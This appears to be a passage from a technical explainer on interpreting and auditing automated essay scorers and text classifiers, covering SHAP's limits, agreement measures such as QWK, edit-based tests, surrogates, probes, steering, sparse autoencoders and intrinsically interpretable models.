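An invented scorer that uses only word count shows why. It gives a mark of 3 to both the 400-word essay being explained and the 200-word baseline essay, so completeness requires the feature score for length to be zero. If the mark falls to 2 at 300 words and climbs back to 3 at 400, a few more words would raise it further. If it instead rises to 4 at 300 words and falls back to 3 at 400, a few more words would lower it. The feature score is zero in both cases, so any rule that uses it to predict the effect of adding words gives the same answer for both and is wrong about at least one.

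The zero credit for "bad" in "not bad" illustrates the same problem. The table compares the toy classifier with one that ignores "bad" completely.

| Words visible | P(negative), toy classifier | P(negative), classifier that ignores "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "not" only | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "bad" only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "not bad" | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In both classifiers, "not" has a Shapley value of −0.30 and "bad" has a value of zero. Integrated gradients gives the same scores. Yet deleting "bad" flips the label of the toy classifier and has no effect on the other. The theorem itself does not cover this example, in which two words are each either visible or hidden. Bilodeau and colleagues proved it for features that vary continuously, and they say the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values.

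The theorem is about the worst case, so models trained on real data might still have informative scores. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tried to infer from the feature scores whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments included no text, so how often SHAP fails this way on an essay scorer is still unknown.

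The theorem does not cover deletion scores, which do not have to add up to a set total. It also does not cover plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes in a feature. But a student cannot make an arbitrarily small change to an essay, because even replacing one letter moves a token's embedding by a fixed distance.

### Testing a specific change

In response to the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that settle it. For example, a single run without the word "bad" shows whether deleting it would change the label, with no need to summarise the model's behaviour on other inputs.

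Broader questions take more runs. Suppose that the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in a feature, and that someone wants to detect any change of at least ε within a distance δ of the present value. With *n* randomly chosen test values, the guaranteed chance of finding a model that is sensitive to the feature is

1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm about a model that ignores the feature. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each test value has at least a 40% chance of revealing the change, so five runs find it at least 92% of the time. For ten features that may vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 runs.

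An appeal usually raises a narrow question, such as whether correcting the spelling would change the mark. Scoring the corrected essay answers this question. It also avoids Hase and colleagues' objection to deletion tests, because the corrected essay is a complete text like those the scorer was trained on.

Someone still has to think of testing spelling, and a feature attribution can suggest what to test even if it is not very faithful. For example, once LIME had highlighted "Posting" in the posts about atheism, removing the message headers from a few posts would have shown whether the classifier relied on them.

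## Checking whether an essay scorer follows its rubric

An examination board needs a global explanation, one that shows whether the scorer rewards what the board's published rubric names across thousands of essays. The board can check this from outside the network, by relating the scores to measurable properties of the writing, or from inside, by examining the network's intermediate computations.

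### What agreement with human raters measures

Suppliers usually report how closely a scorer's marks match those of human raters. The standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks for each essay) / (average squared difference over all possible pairings of human and machine marks)

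QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If human raters give four essays the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a scorer gives them 1, 2, 3 and 3, the average squared difference is 0.25. Pairing every human mark with every machine mark gives an average squared difference of 2, so QWK is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875, a very good result for an essay scorer.

Suppose that the four essays have 100, 200, 300 and 350 words. A program that awards one mark for every full hundred words and a scorer that judges the quality of the argument but is a little harsh on the best essay could both produce these marks. QWK depends only on the marks, so it is 0.875 for both. Only essays whose length and quality don't match could distinguish the two, and an ordinary test set may contain few of them.

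Agreement also depends on which essays are in the test set. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a study in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate psychology essays. The models chose the right degree class for 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. The models gave middling marks to nearly everything, and Cambridge's grades had the narrowest range, which the researchers suspect explains the difference. The models also gave higher marks for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences than the human examiners did. A university could learn little about either problem from the 63% alone.

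### No More Marking's AI judges

Christodoulou and Wheadon defend their company's AI judges mainly with evidence about agreement and expected patterns. Wheadon is No More Marking's chief executive and Christodoulou is its director of education. According to the company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, any school can now use the judges for its own assessments, so both have a commercial interest in whether the judges are trusted.

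An AI judge compares two pieces of writing and picks the better one. Two human judges agree on about 85% of pairs of creative writing, and the AI agrees with human judges on 82–83%. When the company split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results in one session predicted their results in the next about equally well in both groups. In Australian schools, the AI's results for Years 2 to 6 rose quickly with age at first and then more slowly, as earlier research on children's writing would predict.

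A valid judge would produce all of these results, but favoring longer pieces might produce much the same ones, because children write more as they get older and a child who writes a lot in one session probably does so in the next. Measuring how often a program that always picks the longer piece agrees with human judges would show how much of the 82% length alone could explain.

An average can also hide a consistent fault. Suppose one pair in ten compares a short, well-made story with a long, padded one. If the AI agreed with human judges on 86% of the other pairs but only half of these, its overall agreement would still be 82%.

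Christodoulou's reading of the scripts is more informative. After each assessment, she reviews the best and worst pieces and the largest disagreements between human and AI judges. She reports that most of these disagreements arise because a person pressed the wrong button or misjudged a piece with bad handwriting. She has also looked for a systematic way to win an undeserved top mark and has not found one. However, reviewing disagreements cannot reveal faults that human and AI judges share, and pupils with something to gain may find tricks she missed.

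Transcription is another source of error. No More Marking uses an AI to transcribe handwritten work before it is judged, and says that the transcription sometimes improves the writing. The company has a system to catch these changes, but if it misses a corrected spelling or grammar mistake, a judge cannot penalise the original mistake, even when the rubric covers it.

### Editing one quality at a time

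Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, tested whether scorers that agree well with human raters also respond to the qualities in a rubric. They compared five rubrics for English-language writing and found that all of them covered accuracy, complexity of language, and organisation. They then edited essays to change one of these at a time and scored both versions.

The table shows results for 1,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. BERT and DeBERTa, a later variant of it, were trained on 9,900 scored essays, while the three large language models were given only instructions. The last four columns show the average change in score on a five-point scale.

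| Scorer | QWK | Errors corrected | Words swapped within sentences | Language made more complex | All sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.74 | +0.99 | −1.24 | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| BERT | 0.74 | +1.03 | −1.26 | +0.42 | −0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | +0.64 | −0.59 | +0.27 | −0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.39 | +0.64 | −0.41 | +1.19 | −0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | +0.92 | −0.80 | +0.66 | −0.29 |

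DeBERTa agreed with human raters about as well as any scorer in the study, yet it took off only 0.06 points when all of an essay's sentences were put in random order. It did respond to word order within sentences, so its weakness was specific to the organisation of the whole essay. The large language models responded more to this part of the rubric, taking off three to seven times as much as DeBERTa for shuffled sentences, but they agreed with human raters much less. Wang and colleagues attribute the language models' low agreement largely to strict marking.

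The size of these score changes is hard to judge without human marks for the edited essays. Many learners' essays are already loosely organised, so a human rater might not take off much for shuffling either. GPT-4 Turbo made the corrections and wrote the more complex versions, in one case changing "store" to "emporium". It was also one of the scorers, so it may have favoured its own style. None of the edits changed whether an essay answers the question, because changing the content would change the language too. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

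### A scorer built on measured features

Editing essays tests only the qualities someone thought to change. Another approach measures many features of each essay and looks for those that account for the scores.

Kumar and Boulanger (2020), in *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, used only measurements of each essay as input to their scorer. The essays were 1,567 stories about patience by American seventh-graders, averaging 171 words. Software computed 1,592 properties of each essay, such as the number of words, the variety of vocabulary and the overlap between neighbouring sentences. Kumar and Boulanger dropped properties that hardly varied or closely duplicated others, which left 282. They then trained a neural network to predict the mark for style (0 to 6) from these numbers. SHAP, which estimates each input's Shapley value, could therefore explain the scorer directly, without a surrogate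 model.

A high word count raised the predicted style mark by up to 1.5 points, and a low one reduced it by up to 1.0. The rubric's criteria for style are effective word choice and varied sentences, not length. The network may have learned this pattern from the human marks it was trained on, either because the raters rewarded length or because longer stories gave pupils more room to show their style. In either case, the board would know that the scorer uses word count directly, because word count is one of its inputs.

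SHAP also helped explain a scoring error. Two human raters gave a very short, error-filled essay a combined mark of 1, but the network gave it about 3. Several vocabulary and grammar measurements had raised the mark, even though the essay contained fragments such as "R" and "whe". Kumar and Boulanger suspected that the software had treated these fragments as ordinary words, which would make the measurements meaningless.

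They tested the explanations by setting a random quarter of the features to zero and removing the same features' SHAP values from the explanation. For a network with two hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output), when the explanation predicted a change of more than 0.10 points, one occurred 64% of the time, but the explanation predicted only 42% of the changes of that size that occurred. With six layers, the figures rose to 73% and 52%. For changes of more than 0.25 points, they were 79% and 75%. The explanations therefore missed about half of the smaller changes, even with direct access to the scorer's inputs.

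The scorer was also weak. Its best versions matched the human mark exactly for 52–55% of essays, compared with 46% if every essay were given the most common mark.

### A random forest that imitates a transformer

A transformer takes an essay's text as input, so it has no list of measured features to explain. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore trained surrogate models to predict a transformer's scores from measurements of the same essays. Hemenway works for Pearson, a testing company, but the scorers in the study were used only for research and never produced marks for students.

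The study used three writing prompts for Grades 6 and 8, with about 12,700 responses each. For each prompt, Hemenway and Wolfe trained one DeBERTa scorer for Expression, which covers analysis, development, organisation and style, and another for Conventions, which covers grammar and usage. The six scorers agreed well with human raters (QWK 0.78 to 0.89).

Hemenway and Wolfe then computed 61 features of each response and compared four ways of predicting DeBERTa's score from them. They measured fidelity with R², the share of the variation in DeBERTa's scores that the surrogate reproduces:

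R² = 1 − Σ(DeBERTa's score − surrogate's score)² / Σ(DeBERTa's score − average DeBERTa score)²

| Surrogate | Use of the 61 features | R² across the six scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven groups | Averages within six groups the researchers chose | 0.33–0.57 |
| Clusters | Averages within groups of features that rise and fall together | 0.26–0.55 |
| Factor analysis | Up to eight underlying dimensions | 0.43–0.86 |
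| Random forest | All features individually | 0.81–0.95 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the essay has more than four sentences. The forest had the highest R² for every scorer, even though Hemenway and Wolfe gave it a harder test than the other three models. They evaluated the forest on responses it had not trained on, but evaluated the others on the responses used to fit them.

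The comparison is a good reason to check fidelity before interpreting anything. The six theory-driven groups would be the easiest to explain to a teacher, but they leave 43% to 67% of the variation in DeBERTa's scores unexplained.

Even the forest is too inaccurate to explain individual marks. Its typical error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of DeBERTa's scores. If that standard deviation were one point, the forest would typically be off by 0.22 points at an R² of 0.95 and 0.44 points at an R² of 0.81, enough to put some essays on the wrong side of a grade boundary.

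### Features the two traits share

Hemenway and Wolfe applied SHAP to each forest and ranked the features by the average size of their effect, regardless of direction. For the three prompts, the Expression and Conventions forests shared 17, 15 and 18 of their top 20 features. Two random selections of 20 from the 61 features would share about seven. The forests differed mostly in how much each feature mattered, with vocabulary measures mattering more for Expression and clause length and readability mattering more for Conventions.

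Some overlap is natural, since a pupil who develops ideas well may also write better sentences. The features at the top of the lists are more worrying, because their names sound like rubric qualities but they partly measure length. "Cohesion strength", which came first for all six scorers, combines the overlap of words between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. "Response completeness", also consistently near the top, is the number of sentences, capped at five.

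To compare the features with the rubric, one researcher listed which features belonged to each part of it. The next step was to take the 15 most important features for each scorer and work out how much of their importance belonged to features on the list:

rubric correspondence = importance of the listed features among the top 15 / importance of all top 15

The result was 90–95% for Expression and only 12–18% for Conventions. The lists account for much of this contrast, because the two traits share most of their top features and the same feature can match one trait's rubric but not the other's. Cohesion strength, for example, fits Expression's requirement for organisation but has no obvious place in a rubric for grammar.

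The high figure for Expression is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hemenway and Wolfe designed several of the combined features with the rubrics in mind. For example, "Evidence strength" combines response completeness with words that mark a reference to the text. Such a feature could rank highly and count as a match with the rubric even if the scorer rewarded only length.

Hemenway and Wolfe give three possible reasons for the low figure for Conventions. The scorers may rely on general signs of a good response, the features may measure grammar poorly, or the list may omit relevant features. The second is plausible because the grammar check covered only some errors of subject–verb agreement. In the TOEFL experiment, correcting errors raised DeBERTa's marks by about a point, so such a scorer can respond strongly to errors. But those marks were for overall quality, and the essays came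 from a different group of writers. Correcting the grammar of a few hundred pupils' responses and rerunning the Conventions scorers would be a more direct test.

### Why SHAP explains the forest

SHAP runs only the forest. DeBERTa never receives the 61 features, so SHAP cannot test how its score depends on them.

Suppose DeBERTa takes off marks for spelling mistakes, the features miss most of these mistakes, and weak spellers tend to write fewer sentences. The forest could then predict DeBERTa's scores fairly well from the number of sentences, and SHAP would correctly show that the forest relies on this number. Adding five well-spelled sentences to an essay would raise the forest's prediction but might leave DeBERTa's score unchanged. The high R² on held-out responses would not reveal this difference, because spelling and length are related in those responses too.

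Correlated features also make the ranking partly arbitrary, as Caraker and colleagues showed for retrained models. Many of the 61 features are correlated because the combined features repeat information from the simpler ones.

A relationship like the one between spelling and length can also weaken. ETS, a test provider, points out that accurate grammar and clear organisation are often indirect signs of good reasoning, but that AI-assisted writing weakens this connection. A scorer that relied on polished language could have earned a high QWK on older essays and still overrate a fluent but poorly argued essay today.

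### Reading quality from inside the network

A network's activations, the numbers it computes from an essay, contain everything it could use to score that essay, including anything a list of measured features would miss. Fiacco, Adamson and Rose (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, studied the activations of a transformer that scored organisation, main idea, support and language. They extracted components from these activations and matched them with groups of features that people can understand.

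A more common tool is the probe, a small model trained to read one property from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted mark = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + constant

The network does not change. In the earlier example of praise and formality, a probe would recover praise by giving each of the two mixed units a weight of one half.

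In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on six language models, using the same public collection of American school essays as Kumar and Boulanger. They trained each probe on essays from seven prompts and tested it on essays from the eighth. Probes on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an average QWK of 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier system. The probes predicted overall quality best (0.709), with lower scores for organisation (0.590) and conventions (0.542).

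These figures are probably inflated, because Chi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each attention head (one of the sets of attention calculations in a layer) and reported the one that did best on the test essays. Llama 2, another model they tested, has 1,024 heads. If the scores of 1,024 equally good probes varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score would be about 0.06 too high, which is roughly Llama 2's entire lead over the earlier system. Chi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and do not claim to have beaten that system. Their evidence does support the weaker conclusion that the activations contain a good deal of information about essay quality.

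A model may not use this information when it gives a mark. For example, a scorer could store an essay's length in one unit and the strength of its argument in another, and compute the mark from length alone. A probe could then read the strength of the argument perfectly, but changing the unit that stores it would not change the mark. Another problem is that a probe trained to read "quality" may only be reading length.

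### Inside 25 language models

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) altered the models' activations to see whether the score changed, a method called steering. They studied 25 base models with between 0.13 and 10.31 billion parameters. Base models are language models trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The essays came from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English for college students.

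Huang and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict the human marks for 75 responses. They predicted each response's mark using a probe trained on the other responses from the same task. They repeated this for every layer and took the layer with the highest R². To check that the result was better than chance, they shuffled the marks 1,000 times and corrected for the number of layers tried.

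| Task | Responses | Average length in words | Average best R² | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Email giving an opinion | 24 | 117 | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essay | 30 | 214 | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

The marks were clearly readable for the two longer tasks, but this was doubtful for the short answers. Shuffling the marks rules out chance as an explanation, but not length, because it breaks the link between marks and length along with every other link.

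The models also appear to make limited use of the information the probes can recover. R² typically fell by about a third from the best layer to the last, and in 14 of the 75 model-task combinations the last layer's probe did worse than guessing the average mark. The models' own marks correlated only modestly with human marks (median 0.41).

### Separate directions for grammar and vocabulary

The BESTEP rubric has six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument. To test whether the models represent these criteria separately, Huang and colleagues took 26 highly rated responses and had a language model, Llama 3.3, worsen each one on one criterion at a time. "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" for grammar and "Three tuors will be given" for spelling. Two trained raters independently identified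 the worsened criterion in all 104 versions.

Subtracting the average activations of the damaged versions from those of the originals gives a direction for each criterion:

direction for grammar = average activations of originals − average activations of versions with damaged grammar

Two directions have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. After a correction for noise, the similarity was 0.49 between grammar and vocabulary, −0.10 between grammar and relevance of the argument, and 1.00 between grammar and spelling. However, grammar and spelling could be compared only in the short answers, where the criteria were not clearly separate. In the two longer tasks, a criterion's direction was usually more like its own direction in another task than like those of other criteria in the same task.

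Chi and colleagues found much less separation between traits, with an average similarity above 0.8 for five of their eight prompts in all three models they compared. Their method probably explains part of the difference, because they computed directions from ordinary essays with high and low marks. Essays with good grammar tend to have good vocabulary too, so the two directions will be similar. Editing essays to worsen one criterion at a time avoids much of this problem, though Huang and colleagues caution that a grammar edit can still affect spelling.

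### Steering the score

For the steering test, Huang and colleagues added a direction to the activations at one layer while the model was reading a damaged response:

new activations = old activations + α × (average size of the activations at that layer) × direction

Here the direction has a length of one, and α sets the strength of the push, from 0.05 to 0.5. They measured the change in the model's expected mark, which is the average of the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. If a push changes the probabilities from 50% for a 3 and 50% for a 4 to 30% and 70%, the expected mark rises from 3.5 to 3.7.

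The researchers reasoned that if the network controls grammar separately, pushing along the grammar direction should help a response with damaged grammar more than pushing along the vocabulary direction. Five of the six directions raised the marks of responses damaged on the same criterion, by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points, while the sixth, relevance of the argument, had no detectable effect. But matching directions raised marks hardly more than mismatched ones did.

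| Comparison | Advantage of the matching direction, in points | Share of its average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 models | 0.007 | 1.7% |
| Seven models that agree best with human raters | 0.011 | 1.9% |
| Most reliably measured quarter of directions | 0.065 | 8.3% |
| Overlap between the two directions removed | 0.013 | 4.5% |

The last advantage could be due to chance. The third row suggests that noisy measurements hide part of the effect, but even there a mismatched direction worked about nine-tenths as well as the matching one. The spelling and punctuation direction had the strongest general effect. A direction the probes learned from human marks raised the score less than the criterion directions did. Huang and colleagues think this hints that the models' marks depend more on surface features than on the quality a probe can detect.

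They conclude that the criteria share one main control. But their test allows another explanation, because it measures only the overall mark. Suppose a scorer computes grammar and vocabulary marks separately and adds them up. If a response gets 1 point for grammar and 2 for vocabulary, adding half a point to either mark raises the total from 3 to 3.5. The matching direction then has no advantage, even though the two criteria are completely separate. The additional checks also measure the overall mark, so they don't rule out this explanation. It would be better to ask the model for separate grammar and vocabulary marks and check whether the grammar direction changes only the grammar mark.

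The experiment still gives reason to doubt steering as proof that a scorer follows its rubric. A supplier could find a direction, label it "grammar", and show that steering along it changes the score. That would prove little if a direction labelled "vocabulary" changed the score just as much. The Duolingo English Test avoids relying on such evidence by using each language model score for only one part of the overall mark.

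The study's design limits how far its findings apply to scorers in use. Each direction comes from only 5 to 12 pairs of responses, all from one test, and every model received the same grading instructions. Commercial scorers are usually trained further for the task, which could create separate controls or strengthen a shared one. Human raters also let their overall impression affect their marks for individual criteria (the halo effect). The 75 responses have only overall human marks, so Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the models blur the criteria more than people do.

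### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering directions depend on a researcher deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to break the activations down into readable parts without any labels. It is a small network that converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *h*, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs *x* from it. Training minimises

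Σ(*x* − reconstructed *x*)² + λ × Σ|*h*|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second pushes entries of *h* towards zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Ideally, each entry of *h* stands for one idea. For the network that mixes praise and formality in two units, one entry would respond only to praise and another only to formality.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to detectors of AI writing. No comparable study of essay scorers appears to have been published yet.

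Such a study would have to test whether the entries affect marks, as well as whether they are easy to name. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three general language models. They measured how well a language model could describe what each entry responds to, and how well the entries worked for steering. The rank correlation between the two was 0.30, so in a random pair of autoencoders, the one with the more easily described entries was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When they selected the entries that were best for steering, the correlation fell to about zero. An entry that responds clearly to "clear thesis statement" might therefore have little influence on an essay's mark. A supplier would have to change that entry across many essays and measure the effect on the marks before citing it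 as evidence that the scorer rewards a clear thesis.

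## Classifiers built to be interpretable

Surrogates, probes and sparse autoencoders are all attempts to explain a network whose own workings are unreadable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should not base high-stakes decisions on such networks and should use intrinsically interpretable models instead.

### Rudin's argument

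Rudin objects mainly to explaining a model with a second model trained to imitate it. Such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because a perfect imitation would make the original model unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which ones.

An imitation may use different features from the original model even if their outputs always match. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so a second model could reproduce the predictions from race, wrongly suggesting that the first model rates a person as high-risk because he is black. Hemenway and Wolfe's random forest would mislead a school in the same way if it used the number of sentences to predict a penalty for spelling.

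An opaque score is also hard to combine with facts the model doesn't use. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Similarly, a teacher who knows that a fire drill cut an exam short cannot tell how many points to add back for a missing conclusion unless she can see how many the scorer took off.

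These objections would matter less if opaque models were much more accurate, but Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, yet a model with three rules predicts arrests in Broward County, Florida, about equally well. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from data that included free-text repair tickets. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the models' results and correcting the data improved the predictions much more.

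Rudin gives a general reason to expect such cases. Many models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and the larger this group (the "Rashomon set"), the more likely it is to contain a simple model. An accurate, readable model is therefore likely but not guaranteed, and it may be hard to find. She concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that suppliers earn less from a model anyone can copy.

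She therefore suggests a rule against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require suppliers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The supplier of an essay scorer would have to publish the scorer's QWK alongside that of, say, a simple model based on length and grammar errors. Even a board that had already chosen the neural scorer would learn how much of that scorer's agreement with human raters simple features could produce.

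### Why text is a harder case

Rudin's strongest claim about accuracy applies to structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous offences. An essay has no such features until someone decides what to measure. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) notes that handcrafted features are explainable and easy to adapt to new criteria but miss deeper meaning, which matters most when an essay has to respond to a particular prompt. For example, a good answer and an equally fluent essay on the wrong topic can have the same number of linking words and grammar errors.

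The objection that post-hoc explanations imitate the classifier imperfectly also does not apply to every post-hoc method. For example, correcting an essay's spelling and rescoring it involves no second model. However, a readable model also reveals effects that nobody thought to test.

Publishing a model's weights may help students game it. If a scorer gives points for linking words, students will insert more of them. Rudin replies that people can game a system mostly because its designers chose poor measures, and that publishing a model with accurate measures would encourage real improvement. Few writing features are accurate measures, because most are only signs of quality. A student can add rare words without improving an essay, and keeping the weights secret would only hide this weakness.

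### Accuracy on comments and essays

Few studies measure how much accuracy a school would lose by choosing an interpretable classifier. In Das and colleagues' comparison on student comments, logistic regression was only five percentage points less accurate than DistilBERT overall, but it missed 29% of the negative sentences, compared with DistilBERT's 12%. Naive Bayes, another readable word-count method, missed 43%. For a department that reads comments to find problems, these missed sentences would matter more than the gap in overall accuracy.

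Better text preparation could narrow the gap. The word-count models may never have received the word "not", and adding common word pairs would help them with phrases such as "not good". Almutairi's readable model trailed a neural network by only three points, though on a different test set. Because these results are uneven and come from small datasets, a university would do better to train both kinds of model on its own comments than to rely on a published figure.

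*EXPATS* (Manabe and Hagiwara, 2021) compared BERT with a random forest for scoring essays. The forest used only the number of words, their average length and how common they were. Both models were trained on a public collection of nearly 13,000 American school essays. BERT did better overall, but on one of the eight prompts the forest's agreement with human raters (QWK) was 0.723, compared with 0.680 for BERT. A model that doesn't measure an essay's argument can therefore agree with human raters quite well.

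The same three features did much worse when Manabe and Hagiwara sorted Chinese reading passages into six levels of difficulty. The random forest put 40% of passages in the right level, and BERT put 58%. Manabe and Hagiwara expected better features to narrow the gap. A forest of 100 trees is not readable either, so the gap reflects the accuracy lost by using simple inputs rather than by using a model that a person can follow.

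### Additive models

A linear model gives each feature one weight. An additive model is more flexible, because each feature can have its own curve:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ might be an essay's length and *f*₁ the curve that turns length into points. Suppose that an invented scorer starts every essay at 2.0. Its length curve adds nothing up to 150 words, rises steadily to 1.0 at 400 words, and stays flat after that. A second line takes off 0.2 for each error per hundred words. An essay of 350 words with three errors per hundred words gets

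2.0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 2.2

The writer can read the effect of any change from the two lines. Another 50 words would add 0.2, as would removing one error per hundred words, but words beyond the first 400 would add nothing. The calculation requires no sampling or baseline, and anyone who repeats it gets the same answer.

Additive models stop being readable when they have too many terms. Kumar and Boulanger's scorer had 282 inputs, and Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only five to nine things in mind at once. She recommends training that charges for every term:

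minimise (share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of terms)

With λ = 0.01, a term stays in the model only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best small set is difficult because there are about 14 billion ways to choose five features from 282. Rudin reports that newer algorithms can solve such problems within minutes for a moderate number of features, even when the weights must be whole numbers. The result is a table of points that a teacher could add up by hand.

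A short list of weights can still mislead. If a scorer uses both the total number of words and the number of different words, the weight on the second may capture the whole benefit of length, leaving the first with a negative weight. A student would read the negative weight as a penalty for writing more, but longer essays nearly always contain more different words and would still get higher marks. A list of weights also wouldn't reveal faulty features, such as the word fragments that Kumar and Boulanger's software probably miscounted.

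### Select-then-predict models

In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built a text classifier in two parts. A selector processes the whole text and selects which tokens to keep. A predictor then receives only those tokens and returns the label or score. The selected tokens are an extracted rationale, meaning a subset of the text presented as the basis for the output. They are always sufficient to produce the prediction because the predictor has no other input, whereas post-hoc highlights may not be sufficient.

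The selection is a mask, a list in which *z*ₜ is 1 if the selector keeps token *t* and 0 if it drops it. Training minimises

loss = (prediction − correct value)² + λ₁ Σ *z*ₜ + λ₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term penalises every token kept, which discourages the selector from keeping the whole text. The λ₂ term penalises each switch in the mask between keeping and dropping tokens, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

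The comment "The lectures were not bad" shows how the terms interact. Suppose the predictor is the toy classifier and it ignores the first three words. The correct value is 0 because the comment is not negative. With λ₁ = 0.05 and λ₂ = 0.02, the losses are as follows.

| Tokens kept | P(negative) | Squared error | Charge for length | Charge for breaks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
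| "not" | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| "bad" | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| "not bad" | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| whole comment | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.29 |

"Not bad" has the lowest loss, as a reader would hope. But doubling the penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ raises its loss to 0.28, and keeping no words would then give the lowest loss. The developer chooses these weights, and so partly determines how much of the text counts as "the reason."

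The choice to keep or drop a token is not differentiable, so ordinary gradient training does not work for the selector. Lei and colleagues instead sampled masks from the selector's probabilities and adjusted the selector to make masks with low losses more likely.

Because the selector and predictor train together, they can develop a code. Suppose every comment contains a comma and a full stop. The selector could keep the comma if the comment is negative and the full stop if it is positive, and the predictor would learn to classify every comment correctly from the punctuation. For a comma in the middle of a comment, the loss would be 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, lower than the 0.16 for selecting words that express the sentiment, so training would favor the code. The selector would then do all the classifying, and the highlighted comma would not explain why the comment was classified as negative.

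Yu and colleagues described this failure in 2019 and proposed adding a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector drops. Training penalises the selector when the third network succeeds. In the comma example, that network would succeed easily because the dropped words include "not bad".

This remedy leaves a less obvious version of the problem. Take the comment "The labs were great but the feedback took weeks." The selector might classify the whole comment as negative and then pass only "the feedback took weeks" to the predictor, which returns "negative". The highlight looks convincing, and the predictor did use it. But the selector, an ordinary opaque network, had already weighed the slow feedback above the great labs. Jacovi and Goldberg made this objection in 2021.

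The design has further drawbacks for essay scoring. A subset of an essay's sentences cannot show how the whole essay is organised. If the selector keeps more words from longer essays, the predictor can also estimate each essay's length from the number of words it receives.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck forces the network to describe a text in named terms before it gives a result. One part turns the text into a score for each concept, and a second part computes the output from those scores alone. With a linear second part,

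mark = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

where *c* is a concept score and *w* its weight. The table works through an invented essay scorer with three concepts, before and after a teacher corrects the grammar score from 2 to 4.

| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Cohesion | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 |
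| Grammar | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Mark | | | 3.3 | | 3.7 |

If the school rounds to whole marks, the correction turns a 3 into a 4. Each point of grammar is worth 0.2, so the teacher can predict this effect exactly. She can also see that correcting grammar alone could not bring the unrounded mark to 4.0, since a full 5 for grammar would give 3.9. No feature attribution for an opaque scorer would let her calculate these effects.

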